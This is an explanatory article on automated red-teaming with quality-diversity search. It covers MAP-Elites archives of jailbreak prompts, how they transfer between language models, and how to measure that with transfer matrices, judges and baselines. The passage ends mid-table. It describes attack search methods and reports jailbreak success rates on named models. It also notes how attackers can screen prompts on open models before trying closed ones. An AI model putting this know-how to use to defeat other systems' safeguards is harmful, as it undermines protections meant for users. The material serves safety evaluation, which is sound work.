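# Reusing quality-diversity attack archives on other models and as fixed test suites

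## What is a quality-diversity attack archive, and how can it be reused?

A quality-diversity attack archive is a grid of prompts that cause a language model to misbehave. Each cell represents one combination of features, usually a type of harm and a style of attack, and holds the strongest prompt that an automated search has found for that combination. Filling the grid takes thousands of model calls, and the result describes only one version of one model. Developers and evaluators therefore want to know whether the prompts work on other models or later versions of the same one, what they reveal about a model trained on them, and whether the archive can be reused unchanged as a standing safety test.

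Quality-diversity attack archives are used in automated red-teaming. To red-team a system is to attack it on purpose, to find its failures before malicious users do. For a language model, the attack is usually a prompt, and the failure is a response that the developer trained the model not to give. Human testers do this well but slowly, so researchers have automated much of the work. One language model writes the prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third model classifies the answers. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in earlier automated methods. Simply asking a model for attack prompts produces varied ones that seldom succeed, while training it to succeed produces prompts that look much alike. A tester with hundreds of versions of one attack learns little about the target model's other weaknesses.

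### Fitness, descriptors and cells

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that improves solutions by copying, altering and selecting them. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, state its goal as a collection of solutions that differ as much as possible in behaviour, each performing as well as it can. A quality-diversity algorithm divides the space of behaviours into niches, treats every niche as equally important, and looks for the best solution in each, whereas an ordinary optimiser ranks all candidates against one another and converges on a single solution. The best solution found in a hard niche therefore stays in the collection even if it performs much worse than the best solution in an easy one.

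Two functions make this precise. Let X be the set of all possible solutions, here all possible prompts. A fitness function f(x) gives each solution a number for its quality. A descriptor function d(x) gives its position in a feature space, which the experimenter cuts into cells. For every cell z, the search looks for

x*(z) = the x that maximises f(x) among all x with d(x) = z.

The elite of a cell is the best x found so far, which may fall well short of x*(z).

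For attack prompts, f measures how bad a particular model's response is, so it depends on both the prompt x and the model under attack M, and can be written f_M(x). The descriptor normally depends only on the prompt. Replacing M with another model therefore leaves every prompt in its cell but may change every score. The answers to most questions about reusing an archive depend on how closely the new scores follow the old ones.

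### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Most attack archives are built with the algorithm MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robot design, where f could be a robot's speed and d its height and weight. The search then looks for the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight.

1. Generate a number of random solutions, measure the fitness and features of each, and keep the best one for every cell that they reach.
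2. Sample one elite at random from the archive.
3. Mutate it: make a copy with random changes, or cross it with another elite.
4. Evaluate the offspring, recording both its fitness and its features.
5. If the offspring's cell is empty, put it there. If the cell has an elite, replace that elite only if the offspring has higher fitness, and discard the loser.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

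An offspring can land in a different cell from its parent. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most elites had parents from the same region of the map, but the full ancestry of four sample elites passed through many distant regions. A good solution in one cell can therefore lead to a better one in another, which a separate search in each cell would miss.

A cell may stay empty because no solution has those features (physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight) or because the search failed to find one, and the finished grid doesn't show which. The results also depend partly on chance. Independent runs on simulated soft robots produced maps with the same overall pattern but different designs, so a second search for attacks on the same model would probably store different prompts.

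### Rainbow Teaming: the same search with prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Its safety experiments use a grid of ten harm types, such as fraud or violence and hate, by ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings or hypothetical questions. Each cell holds one elite, so a full archive contains 100 prompts.

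Building the archive takes three language models: a mutator that rewrites prompts, a model under attack that responds to them, and a judge that compares the responses. Samvelyan and colleagues call the model under attack the "Target", which becomes confusing when the archive is reused on another model. It is clearer to call it the source model and to keep "target model" for any model later tested with the archive.

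Each iteration draws a parent prompt uniformly from the archive, then draws a target cell, so the target is fixed before the mutation. The robot designer, by contrast, learned a design's cell only afterward. The mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the target's harm type and once to fit its attack style. Choosing the cell first removes the need for a classifier to sort prompts into cells, and it stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories. However, a prompt's label records what the mutator was asked to write, and no separate check during the search confirms that the prompt fits.

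Choosing the cell first also allows the search to spend its effort where the archive is weak. For each cell, F(z) is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, assigns to the elite's response being unsafe. The search draws cell z with a probability proportional to

e^(−F(z)/t), where the temperature t is 0.1.

The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign from the exponent, which would favour the strongest cells, but the text clearly describes a bias towards weak ones. A cell with fitness 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to be sampled as a cell with fitness 0.9.

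Before the source model receives a new prompt, a filter compares the prompt with its parent using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and discards it if the score is too high. A threshold of 0.6 rejects about 24% of mutated prompts. Without the filter, the share of successful prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap among the stored prompts (self-BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun to fill many cells with light edits of the same effective prompt, so a full grid can still hold little variety.

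A prompt that passes the filter goes to the source model, and the judge compares the response with the one that the current elite elicited. The judge repeats the comparison several times, swapping the order of the responses, and the majority vote decides which is more unsafe. The F scores guide the sampling but don't affect this decision. When Samvelyan and colleagues instead replaced an elite whenever Llama Guard gave the new prompt a higher score, the archives did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search had overfitted to Llama Guard. Updates also became rare once the scores reached their maximum, whereas a judge comparing two responses can always pick the more unsafe one.

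Here, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of archive prompts whose response GPT-4 labels unsafe. After 2,000 iterations, it was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with each archive tested on its own source model.

### One cell through two updates

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is told never to reveal how a novel ends, and a tester builds an archive of prompts that make it do so. The archive's rows are genres and its columns are styles of asking. In the cell for detective stories and role play, the current elite prompt gets the chatbot to hint that the culprit is a relative of the victim. A classifier gives this hint a 0.3 probability of being a spoiler.

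This cell's fitness of 0.3 is low, so the sampler soon picks it as a destination. The parent prompt comes from the cell for romances and hypothetical questions. The mutator rewrites the parent prompt for detective stories, then turns it into role play. The result shares few phrases with the parent, so it passes the filter. The chatbot names the culprit's profession in its response. The judge compares the two responses and finds this one more revealing. The new prompt replaces the old one in the archive as the cell's elite, and the cell's fitness rises to 0.6.

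Some iterations later the cell comes up again, this time with a parent from ghost stories. The chatbot refuses the new candidate, the judge prefers the elite, and the archive doesn't change. The tester now has one prompt and no record of the two that lost, although either might have worked on the chatbot of the bookshop next door.

### How later archives differ

Later methods vary what a cell contains. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt whose score passes a threshold, rather than only the best one, so a run ends with roughly 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Wang and colleagues use the grid as a replay buffer, a store of past examples from which several prompt-writing models learn, so a run produces those models as well as the archive. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) stores combinations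 of a strategy and a text encoding, which templates then turn into prompts. The axes vary too. *T-MAP* (2026), which is for agents that use tools, has a grid of eight risk categories by eight attack styles.

Wang and colleagues assign cells after the attack and base the harm type partly on the response. If a prompt is replayed on another model and that model responds differently, the prompt may belong in a different cell. This cannot happen in Rainbow Teaming, where the label comes from the instruction given to the mutator.

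### QD-score and coverage

Two numbers summarise an archive. Pugh, Soros and Stanley introduced the QD-score as a measure of how well a quality-diversity algorithm performs; in the form that Wang and colleagues use, it is the sum of the fitness of all elites:

QD-score = Σ f(x), over all x in the archive.

Coverage is the share of cells that contain something:

coverage = number of filled cells ÷ number of cells.

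Suppose the bookshop archive had only four cells. Three hold elites with fitness 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fourth is empty. The archive's QD-score would be 1.8 and its coverage 75%. If success means a fitness above 0.5, two of the three stored prompts succeed, so the ASR is 67%. Dividing by all four cells instead would give 50%.

Definitions of coverage differ as well. Mouret and Clune divide the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled. Nobody knows that second number for attack prompts, so the studies of language models divide by the total number of cells in the grid. Coverage also doesn't measure success. In Mitra's experiments with strategies and encodings, the search filled 36 of 216 cells (16.7%), but when the target was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no cell contained an attack that the model complied with. Every elite had drawn an ambiguous response at best. The QD-score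 has a related weakness. Ten cells scoring 0.3 give the same total as five cells scoring 0.6, but at a success threshold of 0.5, the first archive contains no successful attacks. The total also grows with the size of the grid and depends on the classifier, so QD-scores are comparable only when both are the same.

### The forms of reuse

The simplest way to reuse an archive is to send its stored prompts, unchanged, to a model that the search never queried and score the responses. This replay tests whether the prompts exploit weaknesses that many models share or peculiarities of the model they were found on. Samvelyan and colleagues replayed prompts between several pairs of models and found that the success rate fell by about half on average.

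An archive can be replayed on a later version of the source model with the same procedure, but the result must be interpreted differently because the developer has probably worked on safety in the meantime. A lower success rate may mean that the model has become more robust in general, or only that it now refuses these prompts and similar ones. A second study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), replays archives in both directions across four generations of Google's Gemma models. Old attacks that still work on new models reveal weaknesses the updates didn't fix, while replaying new attacks on old models shows whether a weakness was already there.

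An archive can also be used as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues had a larger model write a safe refusal for each stored prompt, then fine-tuned the source model on the pairs. They trained on twelve archives and held out three for testing, on which the attack success rate fell below 1%. Samvelyan (2024), in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, adds that the method has helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Replaying the training prompts on the fine-tuned model mainly checks that the training worked, since a model that has seen those prompts paired with refusals should refuse them.

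Someone who wants to rank models can freeze the archive and run it on all of them as a fixed suite, like a benchmark. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the archive contains prompts that the search chose for their effect on one particular model. If that source model is among those compared, it starts at a disadvantage.

All these uses leave the prompts unchanged. In seeding, the old archive becomes the starting population for a new search against a new model, and the search can change the prompts. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), which introduced MAP-Elites, already did something similar. It first builds a map of behaviours and then uses it to help a damaged robot recover. Mouret and Clune describe such a map as a repertoire for starting a new search when the original behaviour stops working. Rainbow Teaming accepts an existing set of prompts as an optional starting point, and Wang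 and colleagues suggest using its output in their own training. Seeding may therefore make even a stale archive somewhat useful, where stale means that its prompts no longer succeed although a fresh search still finds failures.

### Why a grid seems better suited to reuse than a list

A tester could replay the list of successful prompts from any red-teaming exercise, but the grid adds a harm type and an attack style to each prompt. These labels let an evaluator see, for example, that a new model has improved against role play but not against misspellings, while a bare list would give only a single rate. The grid's weak and empty cells also show where the search had little or no success, which a list of successful prompts leaves out.

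Variety also matters. If fifty prompts depend on one trick, a single fix by the developer may disable them all, whereas prompts that work in different ways should fail more independently. Some evidence suggests that quality-diversity search delivers this variety. Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, a method that refines prompts for one specified request at a time, on 100 harmful requests, using the same model to write the prompts. Llama Guard judged that Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests and PAIR on 11. Rainbow Teaming's prompts also overlapped less, with a self-BLEU score of 0.51 against 0.74 for PAIR. These results make it plausible that more of the varied prompts would keep working on other models, but the comparison tested attacks only on the original model.

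Other properties of the grid make the archive less suitable for reuse. Selection favours prompts that work best against the source model, and an archive that keeps only one prompt per cell discards the runner-up even when it exploits a more general weakness. Dang and colleagues object that discarded prompts could have produced better offspring later in the same search, and the loss matters at least as much when the archive is reused on a different model. The categories are also fixed in advance, a limitation that Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge. An attack style that nobody had thought of when the axes were chosen has no cell, and replaying the archive will never show that it is missing.

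## How can we tell whether an archive works on another model?

If 40% of an archive's prompts succeed on a target model, the source and target models may share a weakness, the target may comply with most harmful requests however they are worded, or the judge may count harmless responses as successes. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs the prompts' success rate on the source model under the same conditions, and baselines for the target model.

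### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix arranges replays in a table, with source models as rows and target models as columns. If A_i is the archive evolved against model i, the entry in row i and column j is

T[i,j] = prompts in A_i that succeed on model j ÷ all prompts in A_i.

The diagonal entries, T[i,i], give each archive's success rate on its own source model. Two searches against the same model store different prompts, so Mitra averages each search's results over three random seeds, and Samvelyan and colleagues replay three archives per source model. Even without this variation, a measured rate of 50% from 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%.

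Dividing an entry by its row's diagonal gives the transfer ratio:

R[i,j] = T[i,j] ÷ T[i,i].

A ratio of 1 means that the archive succeeds as often on the target model as on its source. Suppose the bookshop tester has 100 prompts, of which 80 succeed on the original chatbot and 48 on the one next door. The ratio is 0.6, but some of the 48 may have failed on the first chatbot, so the share of working prompts that carried over may be lower. If 40 of the 48 were among the original 80, that share is 50%. *SEMA* (2026), a paper on multi-message attacks, selects the prompts that succeeded on the source model and reports what share of them also succeed on the target. This share suits an attacker who screens prompts on an open model before trying them on a closed one, while the ratio suits an evaluator who replays the whole archive.

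A diagonal entry far above the rest of its row suggests that the prompts are fitted to their source model. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds safety benchmarks from automated attacks, checked for this with a matrix. Some of its prompts include replies from the model used to develop them, which might have made them work better on that model, but the diagonal entries were not notably higher than the others.

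### Why saved scores inflate the diagonal

The search has already scored every elite on the source model, so a tester might be tempted to fill in the diagonal from the saved scores. These are too high, because the search kept those prompts for having scored well. Suppose a cell receives ten candidates, each of which succeeds 20% of the time, and the search tries each one once. The chance that at least one succeeds is

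1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89.

In an archive of 100 such cells, about 89 will record a success, but only about 20 of the 100 prompts will succeed when the tester replays them.

If a second model is exactly as vulnerable as the first, replaying the archive on it also gives 20%. Dividing this by the first model's saved rate gives a transfer ratio of 0.22, which wrongly suggests that the archive is nearly four fifths less effective on the second model. Dividing by the first model's replayed rate gives the correct ratio of 1.

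Real candidates differ in quality, so selection also favors better prompts. Suppose one of the ten candidates succeeds 90% of the time and the others 10%, and each cell keeps the first one to succeed when they are tried in random order. The saved rate is then 96% and the replayed rate about 57%. The search has kept the strong prompt in most cells, but the saved scores still overstate how often the kept prompts succeed.

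An attack search can keep a prompt because of one unusually harmful response. Samvelyan and colleagues' judge compares each new response with the elite's saved one, so the elite can keep its place even if it would rarely elicit such a harmful response again. Repeating the comparison doesn't help, because the two responses stay the same. The QD-score that Wang and colleagues report can be inflated in the same way, because it adds up the highest toxicity score saved for each cell. For their transfer matrix, however, Samvelyan and colleagues rightly prompted each source model again with its own archive.

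Researchers who use quality-diversity search in robotics have studied the same effect. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, treat fitness as a distribution rather than a fixed number, since a robot may walk well from one starting position and fall from another. They explain that MAP-Elites fills its archive with lucky solutions because it never questions an elite that has scored well once. To measure the damage, they build a corrected archive by evaluating every elite another 512 times and using the median. The QD-score loss is then

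(saved QD-score − corrected QD-score) ÷ saved QD-score.

For the archive of 20% prompts above, the loss would be (89 − 20) ÷ 89, or 78%. Across four simulated robot tasks, MAP-Elites consistently estimated its solutions' performance less accurately than the methods designed for noise did. On a walking task, even a variant that only tried random solutions ended with a better corrected archive than MAP-Elites did.

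A search can also correct its scores as it runs. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, point out that only an even luckier solution can displace an elite that scored well by luck, so the saved scores become steadily less realistic. Their method uses a quarter of its evaluations to retest existing elites, and keeps eight candidates per cell so that a demoted elite has a replacement. It matched or beat the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

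A solution's position in the grid can also depend on luck. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) uses the term "illusory archives" for archives whose solutions would, on average, belong in other cells. In Wang and colleagues' archives, the harm type depends on the response, so replaying the prompts could move them between cells even on the source model.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, removes most of the sampling noise. Mitra does this and replays the archives only on other models, taking the results on the original model from the search's own evaluations. However, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) note in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that GPT-4's responses have varied even at temperature 0.

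Even when the source model's responses are deterministic, the search can still select the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 5% of harmless responses as harmful, and a cell receives 20 candidates that all elicit harmless responses. The chance that the cell stores a false success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Replaying the prompt on the source model reproduces the response, and the same judge will probably repeat its mistake. On another model the response is different, the mistake usually disappears, and the tester concludes that an attack failed to transfer when it had never worked.

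Mitra's audit suggests that such mistakes are common. A larger judge reviewed 46 high-scoring responses that the search's judge had labelled harmful, and agreed on only 34 (74%). Measuring the diagonal therefore requires a judge that took no part in the search, as well as new responses.

### The number of attempts

Samvelyan and colleagues count a replayed prompt as successful if any of four responses is unsafe, on the grounds that real users also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

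1 − (1 − p)^n.

A prompt that works 20% of the time therefore scores 59% under best-of-four.

| Success per attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | over 99% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Extra attempts also shrink the measured differences between models. If a prompt works 90% of the time on its source model and 20% on the target, its transfer ratio is 0.22 with one attempt and 0.59 when the best of four attempts counts.

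Two archives with the same average single-attempt rate can have different best-of-four rates. If every prompt in an archive works 20% of the time, the archive scores 20% on one attempt and 59% on best-of-four. If a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, it scores 20% on both. Angell and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by sampling ten responses to each prompt and recording the mean of the judge's scores as the prompt's strength and the maximum as its success. Reporting both shows whether a prompt works reliably or only occasionally.

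### The success criterion and the judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. They tested eight attack methods on three open models and scored the responses in several ways. One method, which translates requests into less widely spoken languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. Many responses neither refused nor helped. Of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

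The success criterion can also change the transfer ratio. In Mitra's Gemma study, transfer rates fell much more than the rates on the source models when success required a harmful response rather than any non-refusal.

Judges also disagree when their criteria are similar. Samvelyan and colleagues had GPT-4, Llama Guard and four of the paper's authors label 100 responses. The humans labelled 70% unsafe on average, GPT-4 66% and Llama Guard 77%. Humans agreed with one another on 83% of the responses, with GPT-4 on 81% and with Llama Guard on 78%, so Samvelyan and colleagues treat both models as good proxies for human judges. That seems fair for estimating a rough overall rate. But the two models differ by 11 points on identical responses, and a tester may well want to detect differences that small between target models. Chance could also explain much of the agreement. GPT-4 and Llama Guard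 agreed on 79% of responses, but two judges assigning labels at random at the same rates would agree on about 59%.

The gap between automated and human judges can be wider in specialised domains. In Samvelyan and colleagues' cybersecurity experiments, the automated judge counted every prompt in the archives for four models as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94% of them.

A judge may also be more accurate on one model's responses than on another's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

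measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The 60% rate results if the judge recognises 90% of that model's real successes and counts 30% of its failures as successes.

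Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which they rarely did with other models. In a transfer matrix, this kind of error would raise every score in that model's column. If people label a sample of each target model's responses, the tester can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR for that model and solve the equation for α.

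### The system prompt

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, can matter as much as a change of model. Samvelyan and colleagues tested their search on Llama 2-chat 7B with and without one. GPT-4 judged 92% of the archive successful without a system prompt, but only 51% with the model's original one, which stresses safety. Llama Guard measured a smaller drop, from 95% to 74%, so the apparent size of the effect depended on the judge. Meta later withdrew this system prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

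The "target model" in a transfer matrix is a model with a particular system prompt and sampling settings. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the more general point that changing the attack procedure, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the measured harm rate without changing the model.

### Which rates are comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They show that one published comparison failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 chances to succeed on each request and the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working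 at least once in 392 attempts.

All entries in a transfer matrix should use the same number of attempts and the same criterion. Each row applies one archive's prompts to every target model, so its entries show which model that archive affects most. They don't rank the models' safety in general, because the prompts are fitted to one source. The entries in a column compare different archives on the same target model. Diagonal entries differ from each other in both prompts and target model, so a high value may reflect either a weak model or a good search.

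A high success rate doesn't necessarily make an archive informative. Kaur compares an attack procedure's chance of eliciting harm from an unsafe model with its chance of doing so from an acceptably safe one. If these chances are 90% and 10%, one failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If both are 90%, a failed attack gives no evidence about whether the model is safe.

### Plain prompts and a fresh search as baselines

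One baseline for a replayed archive is a set of plain prompts, which are the underlying harmful requests without any evolved wording. They should cover the same harm types as the archive and get the same number of attempts, system prompt and judge. Mitra sent 400 plain prompts to each of four Gemma models and measured success rates between 4.6% and 11.3%. If the archive does no better than the plain prompts on the same model, its evolved wording has not raised the success rate.

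The number of attempts has to match because plain requests often succeed when repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B. None succeeded with one response each, but with 100 responses each, their language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, or about 42% according to an informal manual check. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 plain requests at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded on the same model. In the study that supplied these requests, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

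Plain prompts can also reveal faults in the requests themselves. In the same set, up to 94% of the requests in some categories succeeded at the first attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

The other baseline is a fresh search against the target model, with the same grid and budget. Without it, a low replay rate could mean either that the target model resists this kind of attack or that the archive is stale. The failure of a cell's one stored prompt is weak evidence that the whole cell is safe. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attacks on three models and found that the variants of an attack together covered 18 to 33 percentage points more than the best single variant.

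The fresh search supplies T[j,j], the diagonal entry in the target model's column, so a complete transfer matrix includes this baseline. T[i,i] measures how well the prompts worked on their original model, and T[j,j] measures how much a search can find on the target. Like every diagonal entry, T[j,j] should be measured by replaying the prompts rather than taken from saved scores. The search should also be run with several seeds, since Mitra's three searches against Gemma 2 gave rates from 9.7% to 30.6%.

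These invented results show how the baselines change the interpretation of a replay:

| Plain prompts | Replayed archive | Fresh search | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 60% | The archive transfers well |
| 5% | 5% | 60% | The archive is stale |
| 5% | 5% | 8% | The target model resists this kind of search |
| 40% | 45% | 60% | The target model is weak, and the archive adds little |

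Even the third result wouldn't prove the target model safe, because a search with different attack styles or a better mutator might still find failures.

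## Do archives evolved against one model find failures in other models?

Archives evolved against one model usually find some failures in other models, but how many depends heavily on the pair of models. The fullest evidence is the transfer matrix in Samvelyan and colleagues' Rainbow Teaming paper. They ran three searches against each of four open models, then replayed the twelve resulting archives on all four models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A stored prompt counted as a success if Llama Guard labelled at least one of four responses unsafe.

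The entries below are mean success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across the three archives. Parentheses mark archives replayed on their own source model.

| Source model | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | (95 ± 2) | 57 ± 10 | 64 ± 9 | 67 ± 9 | 48 ± 8 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36 ± 5 | (90 ± 4) | 82 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 66 ± 1 |
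| Mistral 7B | 1 ± 1 | 10 ± 2 | (96 ± 1) | 65 ± 4 | 12 ± 1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 ± 2 | 16 ± 9 | 93 ± 1 | (93 ± 1) | 41 ± 2 |

The 16 off-diagonal entries average 46%, about half the diagonal average of 94%. But they range from 1% (Mistral's archives on Llama 2) to 93% (Vicuna's archives on Mistral), so the average is a poor predictor of the result for any particular pair.

### Reading the matrix by row and by column

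Of the prompts in archives evolved against Llama 3, 82% succeed on Mistral but only 36% on Llama 2. These archives have the highest average success rate on the other four models (65%), followed by those evolved against Llama 2 (59%), Vicuna (38%) and Mistral (22%).

Archives from other models average 80% on Mistral, 69% on Vicuna, 42% on GPT-4o, 28% on Llama 3 and 13% on Llama 2. The two Llama models are the hardest to attack with prompts evolved against other models.

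Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round. The average attack success rate is 72% from the two Llama models to Mistral and Vicuna, and 8% in the opposite direction. Testing prompts only on the model they were evolved against would have shown little difference between the models, since a search with 2,000 iterations reached at least 90% on all four.

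The GPT-4o column is especially useful because no archive was evolved against GPT-4o. Of the prompts in Llama 3's archives, 66% succeed on it, compared with 48% for Llama 2's, 41% for Vicuna's and 12% for Mistral's. Samvelyan and colleagues take the 66% as a sign that open and closed models don't differ significantly, but one closed model is weak evidence for that, particularly when the open models vary so widely. The safety ranking of models also depends on whose archives are used, since GPT-4o looks safer than Llama 3 under Llama 2's archives and much less safe under Vicuna's.

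The set-up affects how far these numbers generalise. The same Llama 2 70B model wrote the prompts for all twelve archives and judged them during the search, so the archives may resemble one another more than archives from independent teams would. Llama Guard counted a response only if it violated the harm category assigned to the prompt, so a harmful answer of the wrong kind counted as a failed attack. Allowing four attempts per prompt also raised the success rates. If all of Vicuna's prompts were equally reliable, a best-of-four rate of 93% on Mistral would correspond to about 49% per attempt.

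Llama 2's three archives differ enough that its rates of 57%, 64% and 67% are hard to tell apart, but the gap between 1% and 64% is too large for noise to plausibly explain.

### The same pattern in newer models

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) provides a transfer matrix for newer ones. Its search evolves staged conversations instead of single prompts and has no grid of harm types and styles, so it tests whether evolved attacks as a class transfer, not whether quality-diversity archives do.

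They attacked four open models with 50 harmful requests each. A language model scored each response from 0 to 5 for harm, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. They then replayed successful attacks on the other models, and each table entry is the percentage of replayed attacks that succeeded. The table lists the models from hardest to easiest to attack, based on the percentage of the 50 requests for which the search found a successful attack within ten attempts: 40% for gpt-oss 120B, 76% for gpt-oss 20B, 96% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for Qwen3 8B.

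| Source model | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | – | 72 | 46 | 70 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 24 | – | 70 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | – | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 16 | 64 | – |

In all six pairs, attacks carried over better from the harder-to-attack model to the easier one, averaging 72% in that direction and 20% in the other. Model size does not explain which models were harder to attack, since Llama 3.1 70B was easier than the much smaller gpt-oss 20B.

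Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took the 40 attacks that had earned the maximum score of 5 on gpt-oss 120B and replayed them on five closed models. The success rate was 90% on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5 and on Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates depend on the threshold for success, since only 5% to 28% of the attacks scored 5 again on any closed model. The judge was gpt-oss 120B, the model the attacks had been selected to defeat, which is another reason to trust the ordering more than the exact rates.

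*CCJA* (2025) reports a milder asymmetry for another attack method, on models from the same families as Samvelyan's. Prompts found on Llama 2 and Llama 3 lost no more than 5% of their success on Mistral and Vicuna, compared with attacking those models directly. Prompts transferred from weaker to safer models typically lost about 20%. Rainbow Teaming archives evolved against Mistral lost nearly all their success on Llama 2, so the loss depends on the attack method as well as on the models.

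### A replay scored by toxicity

In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell (2025) ran an evolutionary search against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed its best prompts on six other models. They scored the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API, which rates text for rudeness and abuse. Their search has no grid, and they call a prompt "elite" if it scores close to the current maximum. Ten runs produced 437 different elite prompts.

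Mean toxicity was 0.342 on the source model, Llama 3.1 8B. It was 30% to 54% lower on the targets, at 0.240 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.208 for Mistral 7B, 0.189 for both Phi-3.5 Mini and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.158 and 0.193 for the two small Llama 3.2 models. Some of this drop is probably an artefact of selection. The search scored each prompt once, Shelar and Desell kept the highest score for any prompt that appeared more than once, and no source score in the set is below 0.28. The source scores therefore appear to be saved from the search, and such scores overstate how well the prompts work on the source model. Scoring new responses from Llama 3.1 8B would show how much of the drop remains.

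The small Llama models resisted the attacks most, as the paper's abstract states. Its conclusion says that transfer was strongest within the Llama family, but the results contradict this. One of the Llama 3.2 models has the lowest mean of all the targets, and the other's mean is well below those of Qwen and Mistral. The Llama 3.2 models also refused 25.6% and 43.9% of the prompts, while no target from another family refused more than 1.1%.

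ToxSearch has a quality-diversity version, but its published tests don't show whether the prompts it finds transfer to other models. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) group prompts into "species" that evolve side by side, and they leave transfer for future work. Their longer paper, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), compares this version with the original ToxSearch and with RainbowPlus, using Llama 3.1 8B as the only target.

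### Does diversity help prompts transfer?

Wang and colleagues suggest that archives evolved against one model do find failures in others. They sent prompts that several methods had generated for Google's Gemma-2-9B to five models that none of the methods had attacked: Gemma-2-27B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. They plotted the QD-score and coverage that each method's prompts achieved on each new model. Their own method, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), performed best.

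However, QDRT was already well ahead on Gemma-2-9B. The grid has 14 harm types and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Dividing each QD-score by the approximate number of filled cells gives the average fitness of a stored prompt:

| Method | Coverage on Gemma-2-9B | QD-score | Average fitness per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDRT | 98% | 93.9 | 0.62 |
| Ruby Teaming | 82% | 74.8 | 0.59 |
| GFlowNets | 75% | 77.0 | 0.67 |
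| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 53.2 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 63.9 | 0.72 |

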